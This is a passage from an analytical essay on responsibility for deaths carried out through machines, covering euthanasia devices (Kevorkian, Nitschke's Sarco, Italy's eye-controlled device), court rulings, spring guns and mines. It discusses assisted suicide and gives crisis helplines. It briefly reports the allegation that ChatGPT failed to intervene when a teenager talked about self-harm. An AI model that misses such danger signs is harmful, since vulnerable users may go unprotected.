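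Even if drone crews suffer less than other soldiers, prisons could not expect the same benefit from moving an executioner to another room. Distance protects a drone pilot from being killed, and fear of death is a major cause of PTSD among soldiers. An executioner beside a prisoner strapped to a gurney is already in almost no danger. The move can spare him the sight of the death and perhaps some of the guilt, but the drone studies do not isolate the effect of either.

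### A knife for the president

Bandura quotes a retiring warden who thought there would be fewer executions if jurors had to draw straws to decide who would start the lethal injection. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who specialised in negotiation, had made a similar suggestion about nuclear war in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1981. He proposed that the codes the president needs to order a nuclear attack should be kept in a capsule next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would accompany the president everywhere, carrying a heavy knife, and the president would have to kill him with it to get the codes.

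Fisher wanted the president to look at one person and understand what an innocent death is before ordering millions more. Most of the machines in prisons and armies separate the decision to kill from the act, and his design would only partly rejoin them. The president would kill the volunteer in person, as a sample of what the order meant, but missile crews would kill the rest from a great distance.

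Fisher said that when he described the idea to friends in the Pentagon, they were appalled. They told him that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement, and that "He might never push the button." Fisher plainly thought this reply helped his case, because if a president could not kill one person to launch a nuclear attack, perhaps he should not order it.

But his friends' objection deserves to be taken seriously, because nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy's belief that the president would retaliate. An enemy who thought the president could not bring himself to stab a member of his own staff might be more willing to attack, and millions of people could die as a result. The arrangement would also require the president to kill an innocent person even when retaliation was justified, if it ever is, and the volunteer's consent would not obviously make that right.

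The knife might also fail to make a president think harder about the people under the missiles. The stage-knife experiments suggest that people recoil from some actions even when they know them to be harmless, so a president might refuse only because he could not bear to use a knife. A more callous president, the kind Fisher had most reason to fear, would find it easy to use. Closeness did not stop everyone in Milgram's laboratory either, since 12 of 40 volunteers held the learner's hand to the plate and continued to 450 volts.

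Fisher could answer that distance distorts judgement too, and that his friends had treated the president's usual position, far from the victims, as neutral. The psychological evidence supports him up to a point. It shows that people behave differently when the victim is near, but it doesn't show which position leads to better decisions. Milgram's volunteers were more likely to stop when the victim was close, and stopping was right, but a surgeon who could not bear to cut would be a worse surgeon. Fisher's proposal makes most sense if any launch a president ordered would probably be rash or mistaken, and much less if the main danger is an enemy who doubts that he would order one at all.

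## Why were machines built for people to end their own lives without a doctor's hand?

Two doctors, Jack Kevorkian in Michigan and Philip Nitschke in Australia, built machines so that the person who decides to die also performs the act that causes death. When a doctor injects a patient who has asked to die, the patient makes the decision but the doctor performs the act. Unlike a prisoner on a self-acting gallows, a patient using one of these machines has chosen to die and can still refuse.

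People who are thinking about suicide, or are worried about someone else, can call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, 988 in the United States or Lifeline on 13 11 14 in Australia. All three lines are open 24 hours a day.

### Janet Adkins and Thomas Youk

Kevorkian, a pathologist, wanted to set up centres where people could go to die. In 1988 he asked the prosecutor of Oakland County whether they would be legal and got no reply, according to the Michigan Supreme Court Historical Society's *People v Kevorkian*. He then built a machine that patients could start themselves. In June 1990 he prepared it for Janet Adkins, who was 54 and had Alzheimer's disease, and she became the first person to use it. Nobody but Kevorkian had to agree that she was fit to make the decision.

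Michigan had no statute against assisting a suicide, so the prosecutor charged Kevorkian with murder. The precedents conflicted. In 1920 the state's supreme court had upheld the conviction of a man who helped his wife die, but in 1983 an appeals court had ruled that inciting a suicide was not murder. The judge dismissed the charge, and another murder case failed in 1992. After the legislature banned assisted suicide in February 1993, prosecutors could charge Kevorkian with a lesser crime, but juries kept acquitting him.

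In 1994 the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the ban but ruled that assisting a suicide was no longer murder. Prosecutors could bring a murder charge only if there was probable cause that the death was "the direct and natural result" of the defendant's own act. Justice Boyle dissented because she thought the majority had made people who take part in a killing seem much less culpable than they are. Her worry is understandable, since someone who supplies a machine, prepares it and stands by may contribute far more to the death than the patient, who makes a single movement.

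Kevorkian gave up the protection of that ruling in September 1998, when he gave Thomas Youk a lethal injection himself. Youk was 52 and had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. *People of MI v Jack Kevorkian* (Whitbeck, 2001), the decision on Kevorkian's appeal, quotes a video of the two men talking the day before the injection. Kevorkian told Youk that he needed to sign a form agreeing to a "direct injection instead of using the device, the machine". Youk signed it the next evening, and Kevorkian filmed the injection.

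Kevorkian gave the tapes to the television programme *60 Minutes*. Mike Wallace, who interviewed him, suggested that Youk had been a little reluctant at first because he "thought he was getting assisted suicide". Kevorkian replied that an injection gave "better control". It gave that control to Kevorkian, because Youk would have had to speak up to stop the injection, whereas with the machine he could have prevented his death by doing nothing. Youk had only minimal use of one arm and might have found a machine hard to operate, but Kevorkian did not give Wallace that reason.

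A jury convicted Kevorkian of second-degree murder in March 1999, according to CBS News' *Suicide Doc's Appeal Denied*, and the judge sentenced him to 10 to 25 years in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2001. Kevorkian had asked the court to find a constitutional right to euthanasia, but it refused. Whitbeck pointed out that Kevorkian did not try to argue that he had been assisting a suicide.

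Kevorkian had acted in the patient's place this time, but that may not be the only reason the jury convicted him. He had also dismissed his lawyer, Geoffrey Fieger, and defended himself, and he had dared the authorities on television to charge him. The judge told him at sentencing that the trial had been about "lawlessness", and the Michigan Supreme Court Historical Society thinks his defiance may have counted for more than the jurors' views on assisted suicide. Acting in Youk's place mattered most to the charge, because if Youk had started a machine himself, the 1994 ruling would have made it very hard to try Kevorkian for murder.

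### A laptop in Darwin

Nitschke built his machine for patients whose doctors could legally have given them a lethal injection. Australia's Northern Territory passed the Rights of the Terminally Ill Act in 1995, and it came into force in July 1996. According to Milliken (1996), in *Death on demand is fatal attraction in the Outback*, at least two doctors and a psychiatrist had to examine the patient and confirm that the wish to die did not come from clinical depression. After a 48-hour waiting period, the doctor could give the injection.

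Nitschke instead connected the patient to a machine run by a laptop. Its software, which he called Deliverance, showed the patient three screens in turn. On the last, the patient read that pressing "Yes" would cause their death, followed by the question "Do you wish to proceed?" Bob Dent, who had prostate cancer, was the first person to die under the law, on 22 September 1996. He was also the first of four people to use the machine before the federal parliament overrode the law in 1997.

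The purpose of the machine was to let Dent administer the lethal injection himself, although Triple R's *Future Perfect*, a radio programme marking the thirtieth anniversary, calls Nitschke the first doctor to "legally administer" a voluntary one. Nitschke told the magazine Prospect, "I didn't want to be some sort of executioner." The Science Museum Group's *Euthanasia machine, Australia, 1995-1996*, a description of the device in its collection, says he also wanted the patient to have ultimate control over it. Most of the people who contacted him about the machine were middle-aged or elderly women with terminal cancer. He told Milliken that they were used to running their own lives and did not like being "patronised by the medical system".

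A machine can also give a dying person some privacy. A doctor giving an injection has to be at the patient's side, where a husband or daughter might otherwise sit, but with a machine the doctor can finish the preparations and then move to the other side of the room.

Like Sheriff Kelley in Wyoming, Nitschke had not wanted to be an executioner, but he had campaigned for the law and believed that the death should be the patient's own act. The machine does not seem to have made him feel like a bystander. Dent invited him to lunch on the day of the death, and Nitschke was too nervous to eat, according to Prospect's *My appointment with Dr Death* (2025). Afterwards he mostly felt relieved that the machine had worked.

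Many doctors objected to the law even when the patient pressed the key. The Australian Medical Association wanted it repealed because it ignored doctors' obligation to fight to save life, and the association's president in the territory joined clerics and anti-abortion groups in a court challenge. Nitschke's machine could not satisfy these doctors because doctors still had to approve the death and one still had to connect the patient.

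### What three confirmations confirm

Prospect reports that the laptop's questions were meant to assess mental competence, which is roughly the ability to understand a decision, weigh it up and communicate it. They could assess very little of this. A series of warnings can guard against a patient pressing a key by accident or without understanding what it does, but it cannot show whether she is depressed or whether a relative has made her feel that she is a burden.

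Asking three times hardly helps with those problems, because the same person gives all three answers in quick succession and for the same reasons. If pressure from her family leads a woman to press "Yes" on the first screen, it will probably lead her to press it on the third. A second check is more useful when it comes from somebody else, or from the same person on another day, and the Northern Territory's law required both.

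The territory had a safeguard similar to the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. The doctors and the psychiatrist had to agree, and the patient had to press the key, so any of them could prevent the death. The patient's refusal was stronger than a missile officer's because nobody else could press the key instead. The machine let the doctors avoid performing the act, while the law still made them a check on the decision.

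### The capsule in Schaffhausen

Nitschke left medicine after a dispute with Australia's medical board and moved to the Netherlands. By then he no longer thought that help to die should be limited to terminally ill people. He now holds that anyone of sound mind has the right to end their own life, and that doctors should not be "giving you permission or not to die". This claim is much broader than the one behind the Northern Territory's law, and critics who accept assisted dying for terminally ill people may still reject it. Your Last Right, an Australian coalition of societies that campaign for assisted dying, has opposed his positions.

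Nitschke's later device, the Sarco capsule, began as an idea for Tony Nicklinson, a paralysed British campaigner who could not use his arms and who died in 2012. Nicklinson's version would have responded to his voice. Engineers in Italy have since built a device that a paralysed patient controls with her eyes. The Sarco that Nitschke supplied to The Last Resort, a Swiss organisation, has a button inside.

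Switzerland has allowed assisted suicide for decades, provided the person who dies performs the last act and the helper has no selfish motive. The Last Resort took legal advice and saw no obstacle to using the capsule, but authorities in the canton of Schaffhausen had warned that they would prosecute anyone involved.

On 23 September 2024 a 64-year-old American woman with a long history of illness died in the capsule in a wood in Schaffhausen. A lawyer reported its use to the public prosecutor, according to Swissinfo's *Arrests made over unauthorised use of suicide capsule in Switzerland*. Police arrested Florian Willet, the organisation's co-president, along with two lawyers and a photographer. On the same day the interior minister, Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, told parliament that the capsule was not legal. Swissinfo reported that she gave two reasons: it did not meet product-safety requirements,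 and its use conflicted with the purpose of the law on chemical products.

*Assisted Suicide with Sarco capsule in Switzerland* (Pilottin and Hotz, 2025) considers whether such a capsule counts as a medical device and needs its own safety rules. This matters because a person using a machine alone depends entirely on whoever designed and tested it. Missouri had the same problem with Leuchter's injection machine.

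The prosecutor at first suspected Willet of intentional homicide, and he spent about ten weeks in custody. On 2 December 2024 the prosecutor released him and dropped that suspicion, but said he was still strongly suspected of inciting and assisting a suicide, according to an AFP report in Fortune. Willet died in May 2025.

The Last Resort had said that Willet was the only other person present at the death. But according to Swissinfo's *Journalist data can be used to investigate suspicious Swiss suicide*, the photographer, who worked for the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, later described witnessing it with members of the organisation. She argued that the police could not search her cameras and phone because the law protects journalists' sources. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court ruled against her because she was herself a suspect.

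Nitschke has a film that he says proves the woman got into the capsule and pressed the button without help. If he is right, the film is good evidence against homicide. It is much weaker evidence on the remaining suspicion, because a film of her pressing a button cannot show whether anybody encouraged her or what the helpers hoped to gain. The Last Resort charges nothing for its services, which counts against a profit motive but not against every kind of personal gain.

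By January 2026, prosecutors had not decided whether to bring charges. In June, they obtained access to documents from a law firm that had advised The Last Resort, according to Fehlmann (2026), in *Staatsanwaltschaft darf Dokumente von Anwalt zu Sarco-Kapsel sichten*. By then they had been investigating the death for 21 months, although the triggering act was supposed to be beyond dispute.

### Software instead of a psychiatrist

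Nitschke had to search across Europe for a psychiatrist who would approve the first use of the capsule. He wants software to give that approval instead. *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide who can* (Farrant, 2026) describes his plan, in which a person would talk to an avatar on a screen. If the software judged that the person had mental capacity, it would switch the capsule on for 24 hours. After that, the person would have to take the test again.

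Each of these arrangements leaves doctors with a different part to play:

| Case | Who had to approve | Who performed the triggering act | Who watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adkins, 1990 | Kevorkian | Adkins | Kevorkian |
| Youk, 1998 | Kevorkian | Kevorkian | Kevorkian, with a camera |
| Deliverance, 1996–97 | doctors and a psychiatrist | the patient | Nitschke |
| Sarco, 2024 | a psychiatrist | the woman who died | Willet and perhaps a photographer |
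| Sarco with the planned test | software | the person who is to die | possibly nobody |

The software would take over authorising the death, though it would not choose who was to die. Early versions exist, but nobody independent has validated them. For now, Nitschke hopes to run the test alongside a psychiatrist's assessment.

He argues that psychiatrists are unreliable. He says he has seen different psychiatrists give the same patient contradictory answers, and that they bring their own preconceptions about suicide to the assessment. Both complaints may well be fair. Someone whose request depends on which psychiatrist is available has reason to feel badly treated.

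But if psychiatrists disagree as much as Nitschke says, it is hard to see how he could show that the software was right. A developer would normally test it against expert judgements, which he argues are inconsistent. Software trained on those judgements might learn the experts' biases. It could give the same person the same answer every time, which would be fairer in one way, but that answer could still be wrong.

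Repeated testing could make a wrong pass more likely. Suppose the software wrongly passed one in ten people who lacked capacity, and anyone who failed could try again. If the attempts were independent, about 41% of such people would have passed by the fifth. Real attempts would not be independent, but people might also learn which answers would pass. A psychiatrist who saw the same person five times would at least want to know why they kept coming back.

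Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decisions, told Euronews in 2021 that such systems would probably undermine autonomy, because people could not see how the systems reached their conclusions. Other critics fear that software would mistake distress for consent. Farrant connects this worry with a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT failed to intervene when he talked about harming himself. A general chatbot and a capacity test are different tools, but both have to recognise from a conversation that somebody is in danger. Nitschke says he has not found a psychiatrist who likes his idea.

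Even a perfect capacity test would miss part of what a good doctor looks for. A man can fully understand his decision and still be making it because his children have told him his care costs too much. A psychiatrist can ask to see him alone, speak to the family and notice when his account changes. A doctor may also find that the wish to die comes from something treatable, such as depression or badly controlled pain, and such wishes often pass with treatment.

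Requiring a doctor to give the injection adds a further safeguard, because a doctor with doubts can refuse at the last moment. A machine that spares the doctor this task removes that safeguard. Nitschke could reply that a refusal may reflect squeamishness or religious belief more than doubt about the patient, and that it leaves the patient suffering. That harm is real, but a patient who has been wrongly refused can usually ask another doctor, whereas a wrong approval by the software may leave the patient dead by the next day.

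The case for letting the patient act is therefore much stronger than the case for removing the doctor. A patient who has to act can stop the process by doing nothing, and no doctor has to kill anyone. Both benefits remain if people assess the patient first, rather than software or no one. The Northern Territory's law gave the patient control of the machine but still required other people to examine the decision beforehand.

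Nitschke's latest idea, which he described to Prospect, is an implant for people who fear dementia and want to die once it is advanced. It would signal the wearer from time to time and cause death if the wearer ignored the signal for long enough, so doing nothing would no longer keep the wearer alive. Nitschke calls this taking responsibility for one's own death. But the wearer would have made the decision earlier, perhaps by years, and by the time the implant acted might be fairly content and have no idea what the signal meant.

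## What makes an act done through a machine the user's own?

Nitschke's patients in Darwin pressed the key themselves because they and he preferred it, although a doctor could legally have given the injection. In Italy, assisted suicide is lawful in some circumstances, but only if patients administer the drug themselves. A doctor who performs the triggering act commits the crime of killing a consenting person, which carries six to fifteen years in prison. Between 2024 and 2026, a woman in Tuscany known publicly as "Libera" made the courts decide how this rule applies to somebody who cannot move her arms or legs.

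### A right that needed a working hand

Italy has no statute on assisted suicide, so the rules come from its Constitutional Court. In 2019 the court ruled on the case of a man who was paralysed and almost blind after a road accident. He had travelled to Switzerland with an activist's help and started a device there by biting on it. Frati, Albore and colleagues list the court's four conditions for such help not to be a crime in *The night is dark and full of hesitation*. The patient must have an irreversible illness, find the suffering intolerable, depend on life-sustaining treatment and be able to make free and informed decisions. The public health service must verify these conditions and consult an ethics committee.

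Libera had multiple sclerosis, which had paralysed her from the neck down. She applied to her local health authority in March 2024, according to the Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 132/2025* (2025), the Constitutional Court's judgment in her case. The authority turned her down because she was not on life-sustaining treatment. It approved her that September, after a new ruling had made clear that the condition also covered people who had refused such treatment, as she had refused artificial feeding. (The court has since declined to drop the condition altogether, as the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Constitutional Court* (2026) reports.)

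The patient could in theory have swallowed the drug, but her illness had damaged her ability to swallow and she was terrified that the attempt would fail. The alternative was an intravenous device, but the health authority could find none on the market that a patient could start with her voice, mouth or eyes. So she asked a court in Florence to let her doctor act for her. In April 2025 the judge asked the Constitutional Court whether the ban on killing a consenting person could stand in a case like hers.

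### The argument over the ban

The Florence judge thought the ban, which is meant to protect life, made a patient's rights depend on the accident of which muscles the disease had spared. The ban also failed the patients in the worst condition, who probably suffered most. Libera's lawyers called the distinction between taking a drug and receiving it from somebody else "formalistic". They added that a person with a progressive disease might feel forced to die earlier, while she can still move, because she knows that nobody may act for her later.

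The government's lawyers replied that a patient who lets somebody else act "loses control" over how the killing unfolds. They said this matters most if she changes her mind at the last moment.

Two other patients, whom the judgment calls V. L. and M. G., took the government's side. Their condition resembled Libera's, and they wanted to keep control of the physical act as well as the choice. They feared that any exception would weaken the protection around their own lives. Libera's lawyers pointed out that nobody could force them to use an exception. That addresses the fear of compulsion, but V. L. and M. G. also objected that a law letting doctors kill only patients like them would treat their lives as less worth protecting.

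In July 2025 the Constitutional Court declined to decide whether a third party may administer the drug. It held that the Florence judge had relied on a market search by a regional purchasing body, when he should at least have asked the national health institute whether a usable device existed. It also recalled that the man in the 2019 case had operated his device with his mouth. The court said that if a device was available within a reasonable time, given Libera's suffering, she had a right to it and the health service had to supply it. LaPresse wrongly reported this as a ruling that third parties may not administer the drug.

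Luccioli (2025), in *Gli equilibrismi della Corte costituzionale e della giurisprudenza di merito*, accuses the court of twisting the case back towards assisted suicide to avoid ruling on consensual killing. She thinks it should have accepted that no device was available and decided whether the ban was fair to people who cannot press a button. The criticism has some force, because Libera had asked about equal treatment and the court responded by requesting equipment. In the court's defence, constitutional courts generally avoid rewriting the criminal law when they can resolve a case without doing so, and a working device would resolve this one.

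### Nobody wanted to build it

That October the Florence judge found that existing eye-controlled communication aids could be adapted for assisted suicide. He ordered the health authority to provide a device within 15 days, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Judge orders Asl to provide device for assisted suicide*. The private companies that the authority had approached then refused to develop one, and it could not force them to.

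The judge appointed the National Research Council, Italy's main public research body, as the court's technical assistant. His final order (Tribunale di Firenze, 2026) repeats the requirement that the council adapt existing equipment into a system that worked safely and could turn the patient's will into a "free, conscious and unequivocal" act.

An eye movement is harder to treat as an "unequivocal" choice than a button press, because people also use their eyes to see, and a patient has to look at a screen to read it. Designers of eye-controlled equipment therefore have to distinguish looking from choosing. The council's software required Libera to complete a sequence of confirmations with her eyes before anything would start, and she could stop at any point before the final activation.

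As with the questions on Nitschke's laptop, repetition guards mainly against accidents. Suppose the software registered an idle glance as a confirmation one time in twenty. If its errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 8,000 times. They would not be independent if the software miscalculated where Libera was looking, since it might then misread every glance in the same way. This is one reason it mattered that the technicians calibrated the eye-tracker to Libera herself.

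Completing a sequence is also some evidence that the patient is conscious, because somebody drifting in and out of awareness would probably fail to finish it. But an eye-tracker cannot establish that a decision is free. For that, the court relied on the medical commission that had examined her, the ethics committee, and the wording of the order, under which her doctor would assist "if and when" she decided to go ahead.

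### A trial at home

On 27 February 2026 the council's technicians tested the device at Libera's home with a harmless liquid. Her doctor, her lawyers and officials from the health authority attended. The technicians ran the device first unconnected, and then connected to her to match real use as closely as possible. They found no technical problems.

The tests described in the order show that the device would start when Libera told it to. The order does not mention testing whether it would stay inactive while she looked around, or whether she could stop the sequence halfway. The engineers may well have checked both, since they gave the court a separate test report. For a lethal device, a false start is far worse than a failure to start, because a patient can usually try again if the device fails to start.

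The council had also asked the health ministry whether the device needed approval. The ministry replied that it was not a medical device. European law reserves that term for products intended to diagnose, treat or relieve disease, compensate for an injury or disability, or otherwise protect health, and the ministry held that this device served none of those purposes. It considered the purpose of the whole system, which was to bring about a death, though one could object that a switch for a woman who cannot use her hands compensates for a disability.

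Its answer removed a legal obstacle, but it also meant that the device was not covered by the rules requiring manufacturers to show that their products are safe. The ministry recommended tests by an accredited laboratory instead. At the final hearing, on 17 March, the government's lawyers conceded that this was only advice. The judge decided that Libera should not have to wait for more tests. He reasoned that the council was itself competent to test equipment and had built the device from recognised medical products. He ordered the health authority to make the device available to her doctor, and said that his decision applied only to her case.

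Libera died at home on 25 March, aged 55, the first person in Italy to use such a device, LaPresse reported. The medical commission had approved her request eighteen months earlier. Maciocchi's *First assisted suicide with an eye-activated device made by the CNR* quotes a message in which she hoped that nobody else would have to wait two years for a right they already had. The secretary general of the Italian bishops' conference, Giuseppe Baturi, would not comment on her case but said that society should put its resources into supporting sick people and their families.

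Two months later, a Senate committee working on an assisted-suicide bill asked the research council's president whether such devices existed. According to Il Post's *Il capo del CNR sta ostacolando la legge sul suicidio assistito* (2026), he answered that no device that complied with European rules was available, and that he knew of no studies or trials aimed at building one. Il Post calls the reply false. The first part may have been literally true, because the ministry had said that the European rules did not cover a device with this purpose. The second part is very hard to reconcile with the machine his council had delivered in March. The Senate sent the bill back to committee.

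Luna's *Fine vita, donna con Sla ottiene il dispositivo per il suicidio assistito* (2026) reports that in August a court in Torre Annunziata upheld an urgent claim by a woman near Naples who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, and that the device was to come from Tuscany. TG Toscana's *Suicidio assistito* (2026) reported on 3 December that the Tuscan health authority had since obtained the outside certification that Libera's judge had decided not to wait for. The health service can now provide the device without a judge's order. NoiTV's *Fine vita anche per le persone immobilizzate* (2026) reports that the device has been used a second time, in Campania, the region around Naples.

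### A husband and wife in Germany

German law also allows helping with a suicide but punishes killing someone at their request. Its courts distinguish the two by asking who had *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act. In June 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice used this test to acquit a woman who had given her husband the injections that killed him (BGH 2022).

The husband had been in pain for decades and was bedridden. His wife, a retired nurse, looked after him at home. In August 2019 he told her that he wanted to die that day. He took medicines himself and then asked her for injections. She had been giving him his injections for years because arthritis made it hard for him to prepare them. A court in Stendal convicted her of killing on request and gave her a suspended sentence of one year. It reasoned that he had placed his life in her hands, since he could not know how long he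 would still be able to save himself.

The Federal Court of Justice thought this view was too narrow, because under the couple's overall plan the medicines and the injections made up a single life-ending act, and the husband alone decided whether it would happen. He had meant the injections mainly to make sure he died, so it was more or less chance that they were what killed him. He stayed conscious for a while after his wife had finished injecting him and could have told her to call an ambulance, but instead he asked whether she had given him all the injections in the house.

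A 1963 case before the same court helps to show where German courts draw the line. A man and a woman had tried to die together in a car, and the man had to keep operating the means of death until he lost consciousness. The woman could have got out or stopped him, but the court held that he was in control because their plan left the event in his hands to the end. In Stendal, by contrast, the wife's part was over while her husband could still change his mind.

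The court wrote that the decisive question is who carries out the life-ending act with his own hand. This is hard to reconcile with the result, since the wife gave the fatal injections. The judges reconciled the two by treating the whole evening as one act and refusing to separate active from passive behaviour by bodily movements alone. Thome (2022), in *Examensrelevante Rechtsprechung*, a case note for law students, observes that the court kept the established test but stretched it, and so seems to have moved away from its earlier criteria.

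A discussion paper from the Evangelische Akademie, a Protestant academy, asks whether people can escape responsibility for an act by regarding themselves as somebody else's "human tool". Legally, the wife did escape it, at least as far as a criminal conviction was concerned. Morally, the comparison with a tool is a poor one, because the wife, a retired nurse, knew what the injection would do and could have refused to give it, unlike the ox at Halifax. Her husband may have governed the event while she still shared responsibility for it. Anyone who thinks she was right to help him can accept this, because people are responsible for their good acts too.

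### Who can prove it?

In Italy, the wife would probably have been guilty, because she made the last movement. The German control test alone might not have protected Libera's doctor, because she would have received death passively from another person's hand and might have had no real chance to reverse it afterwards. But the German judges added that they were inclined to make an exception for people who need somebody else to carry out their free decision to die. This exception is not yet settled law, because the judges did not need it to acquit the wife.

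The German test seems fairer to the couple, but it is much harder to apply. A court has to work out what the dead person planned, how he understood the other person's part in it, and what he could still have done afterwards, often with the defendant as the only living witness. The wife in Stendal asked her husband for a farewell letter because people might otherwise think she had murdered him. He saw no need at first, but then wrote in a notebook that he did not want to go on living in such pain and had forbidden her to call a doctor. A spouse who had committed murder could tell much the same story as she did, and without the notebook the judges would have had far less to support her account.

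It is usually easier to find out who moved last than what the couple planned, because witnesses can see a patient drink from a glass or press a switch. With an eye-controlled device, someone across the room cannot easily tell which glance was the answer, so the proof depends on the software, its calibration and any record it keeps.

### Without a machine

In Canada, Libera would not have needed a machine. Since 2016 the Criminal Code has allowed a doctor or nurse practitioner to give the drug to an eligible patient after two independent practitioners assess the request. Patients may also take it themselves where that option is available, but very few do. This suggests that most people who seek an assisted death do not care greatly about performing the last act, though some may never have had a practical choice. Performing it matters a great deal to others, such as V. L. and M. G.

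Immediately before acting, a Canadian clinician normally has to offer the patient a chance to withdraw and obtain express consent. If the patient has difficulty communicating, the clinician must provide a reliable way to communicate. Under these rules, Libera could have answered with her eyes, and her doctor would then have acted.

In Tuscany, software tracked Libera's eyes through a sequence of confirmations and then activated the switch. If a doctor had watched her eyes through the same sequence and pressed the switch when she finished, her decision, her reasons and her glances would have been the same. An honest and competent doctor would also have stopped if she had stopped halfway. Yet Italian law would treat using the software as assisted suicide and the doctor's act as a serious crime.

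If the software works properly, Libera can prevent her death without relying on anybody's honesty or attention. A doctor might misread a glance, or talk himself into going ahead because he was sure he knew what she wanted. This is the government's point about control, and it is a good one. But the eye-tracker would register only where she looked, while a doctor might notice that she was frightened and ask whether she wanted to wait.

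Since 2021, an exception in Canadian law has allowed a patient to waive final consent to an assisted death in writing if her natural death is reasonably foreseeable and she is likely to lose the capacity to consent. If she has lost that capacity by the agreed date, the clinician may go ahead unless she shows refusal or resistance by words, sounds or gestures, so doing nothing no longer keeps her alive. Involuntary reactions to being touched do not count as refusal, so the clinician has to judge which of her movements she means. Libera's confirmations were also meant to establish which movements she intended, but in her case an unclear movement would have left her alive.

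### How much the last movement matters

Italian law does not consistently treat the last movement as decisive. If a patient on a ventilator asks to stop treatment, a doctor may switch the machine off and sedate the patient while death follows. The Constitutional Court relied on this in 2019 when it argued that an absolute ban on assisting suicide was unreasonable. Defenders of the distinction say that the illness kills the patient in such cases. They may be right, but then their principle concerns the cause of death and cannot explain why Libera may start the device when her doctor may not, since the illness does not kill her in either case.

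The case of the hooded prisoners in Colorado shows that making the last movement isn't enough to make a death one's own, either. Unlike them, Libera understood what the device would do and would have lived if she had done nothing.

The husband in Germany also understood what would happen, and as far as anyone can tell his wife would have put the injections away if he had asked. By this standard he and Libera both brought about their own deaths, although a machine carried out her decision and a person carried out his. Having the patient make the last movement seems to matter mainly because it protects the patient's power to refuse, and because outsiders can usually check it. These are good reasons for a law to prefer self-administration, but weaker reasons to insist on it when a patient cannot move and nobody has built a suitable device, since other safeguards could protect much the same power.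 For example, the law could let a doctor act only on a sign given at that moment, and only if an independent witness agreed that the patient had given it. The witness could then prevent the death, as either of two missile officers can prevent a launch. V. L. and M. G. would still object, because such a law would let somebody else kill a patient like them.

Now that the health service has a certified device, most of the practical unfairness that Libera complained of should disappear for patients who can control their eyes, but it will remain for those who cannot. The Florence judge worried that Libera's disease might take away her few remaining movements while she waited. A patient who had lost even eye control could not use an eye-tracker, and could bring the same question back to the Constitutional Court.

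## What do mines, drones and remote guns leave for a person to decide?

Libera had to understand what her device would do and choose to start it, but a hidden gun or a mine goes off when somebody moves, whatever that person wants or understands. English landowners set such weapons against poachers and thieves long before armies laid mines by the million, so judges had to decide whether the person who touched the wire or the person who strung it had fired the shot.

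### The gun among the tulips

A man near Bristol grew expensive tulips in a walled garden almost a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth more than £20, he set a spring gun there, with wires across several paths, and gave no warning. The gun shot a man who had gone in to fetch a stray peafowl.

The injured man won his case, *Bird v Holbrook*, in May 1828. Judge Burrough said that the gardener could not even have taken the man into custody if he had been there, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

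In 1820 another English court had decided the other way. In *Ilott v Wilkes*, a man gathering nuts stepped on a wire in a wood where the owner had hidden nine or ten spring guns. The man had known the guns were there, and one of the judges concluded that firing the gun was his own act. In an American case, *United States v. Gilliam*, the judge said the law held a victim who had received notice "to be his own executioner", much as newspapers said of the men on Colorado's gallows.

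*The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926) attributes Parliament's 1827 ban on spring guns to the outcry over the nut-gatherer's case. The ban exempted guns set at night to protect a dwelling house. The Bristol gun went off before the ban. Chief Justice Best, who sat on both cases, put most weight on the missing warning, so the gardener might have won if he had put up a sign.

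In 1840 a Connecticut judge, Sherman, rejected the idea that a trespasser who treads on the wire of a spring gun fires it himself. The case, *Johnson v. Patterson*, concerned a man who had scattered poisoned meal to kill a neighbour's trespassing chickens. Sherman pointed out that a trespasser hopes to avoid the wire, whereas the owner has set the gun to shoot him if he treads on it. If the owner announces that he will stand in his field and shoot anyone who comes in, and then does so, the people he shoots have ignored a warning, but they have not shot themselves. English lawyers agreed that the owner would be liable if the gun shot a neighbour with a right of way, although the neighbour treads on the wire just as a trespasser does. Sherman concluded that the English lawyers had confused who did the act with who was in the wrong.

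He also objected that a spring gun kills "without the interposition of any intelligent being", so a malicious poacher and a confused wanderer suffer the same penalty.

The Iowa Supreme Court applied the principle in 1971. After ten years of break-ins and vandalism at their unoccupied farmhouse, Edward and Bertha Briney rigged a shotgun to fire when somebody opened a bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. A month later Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, and the shot blew away much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $30,000. The court upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (Moore, 1971) and quoted a standard statement of the law that an owner may not use a mechanical device to do what he could not lawfully do in person.

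Like Sherman, one judge thought intention mattered. He dissented because he thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to shoot an intruder or only to frighten him. But Briney did not explain why he had loaded a gun that was only supposed to frighten people.

Bohlen and Burns doubt that the principle always holds. An owner may put up barbed wire, although it will scratch harmless trespassers whom he would have no right to scratch himself. They explain that an owner who is present can tell a burglar from a lawful visitor, give a warning and use no more force than he needs, while a fence cannot. The law still tolerates a few scratches because nobody can guard a whole boundary, but that reason does not excuse deaths. Moore lists a case from Virginia in which a spring gun killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked front door of a shoe repair shop.

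Bohlen and Burns nevertheless found American courts almost unanimous that an owner was not liable if his gun hit somebody he could lawfully have shot in person. His liability therefore depended on who happened to set it off. Iowa has since closed this gap. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it an offence to set a gun that can seriously injure the person who springs it, whoever that person is.

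### The same explosive, with somebody watching

Under the 1997 Mine Ban Convention, often called the Ottawa Treaty, a weapon's legal status depends on what is meant to set it off. Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine* defines the term as any mine meant to be set off by the "presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to disable, injure or kill. Members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer such mines.

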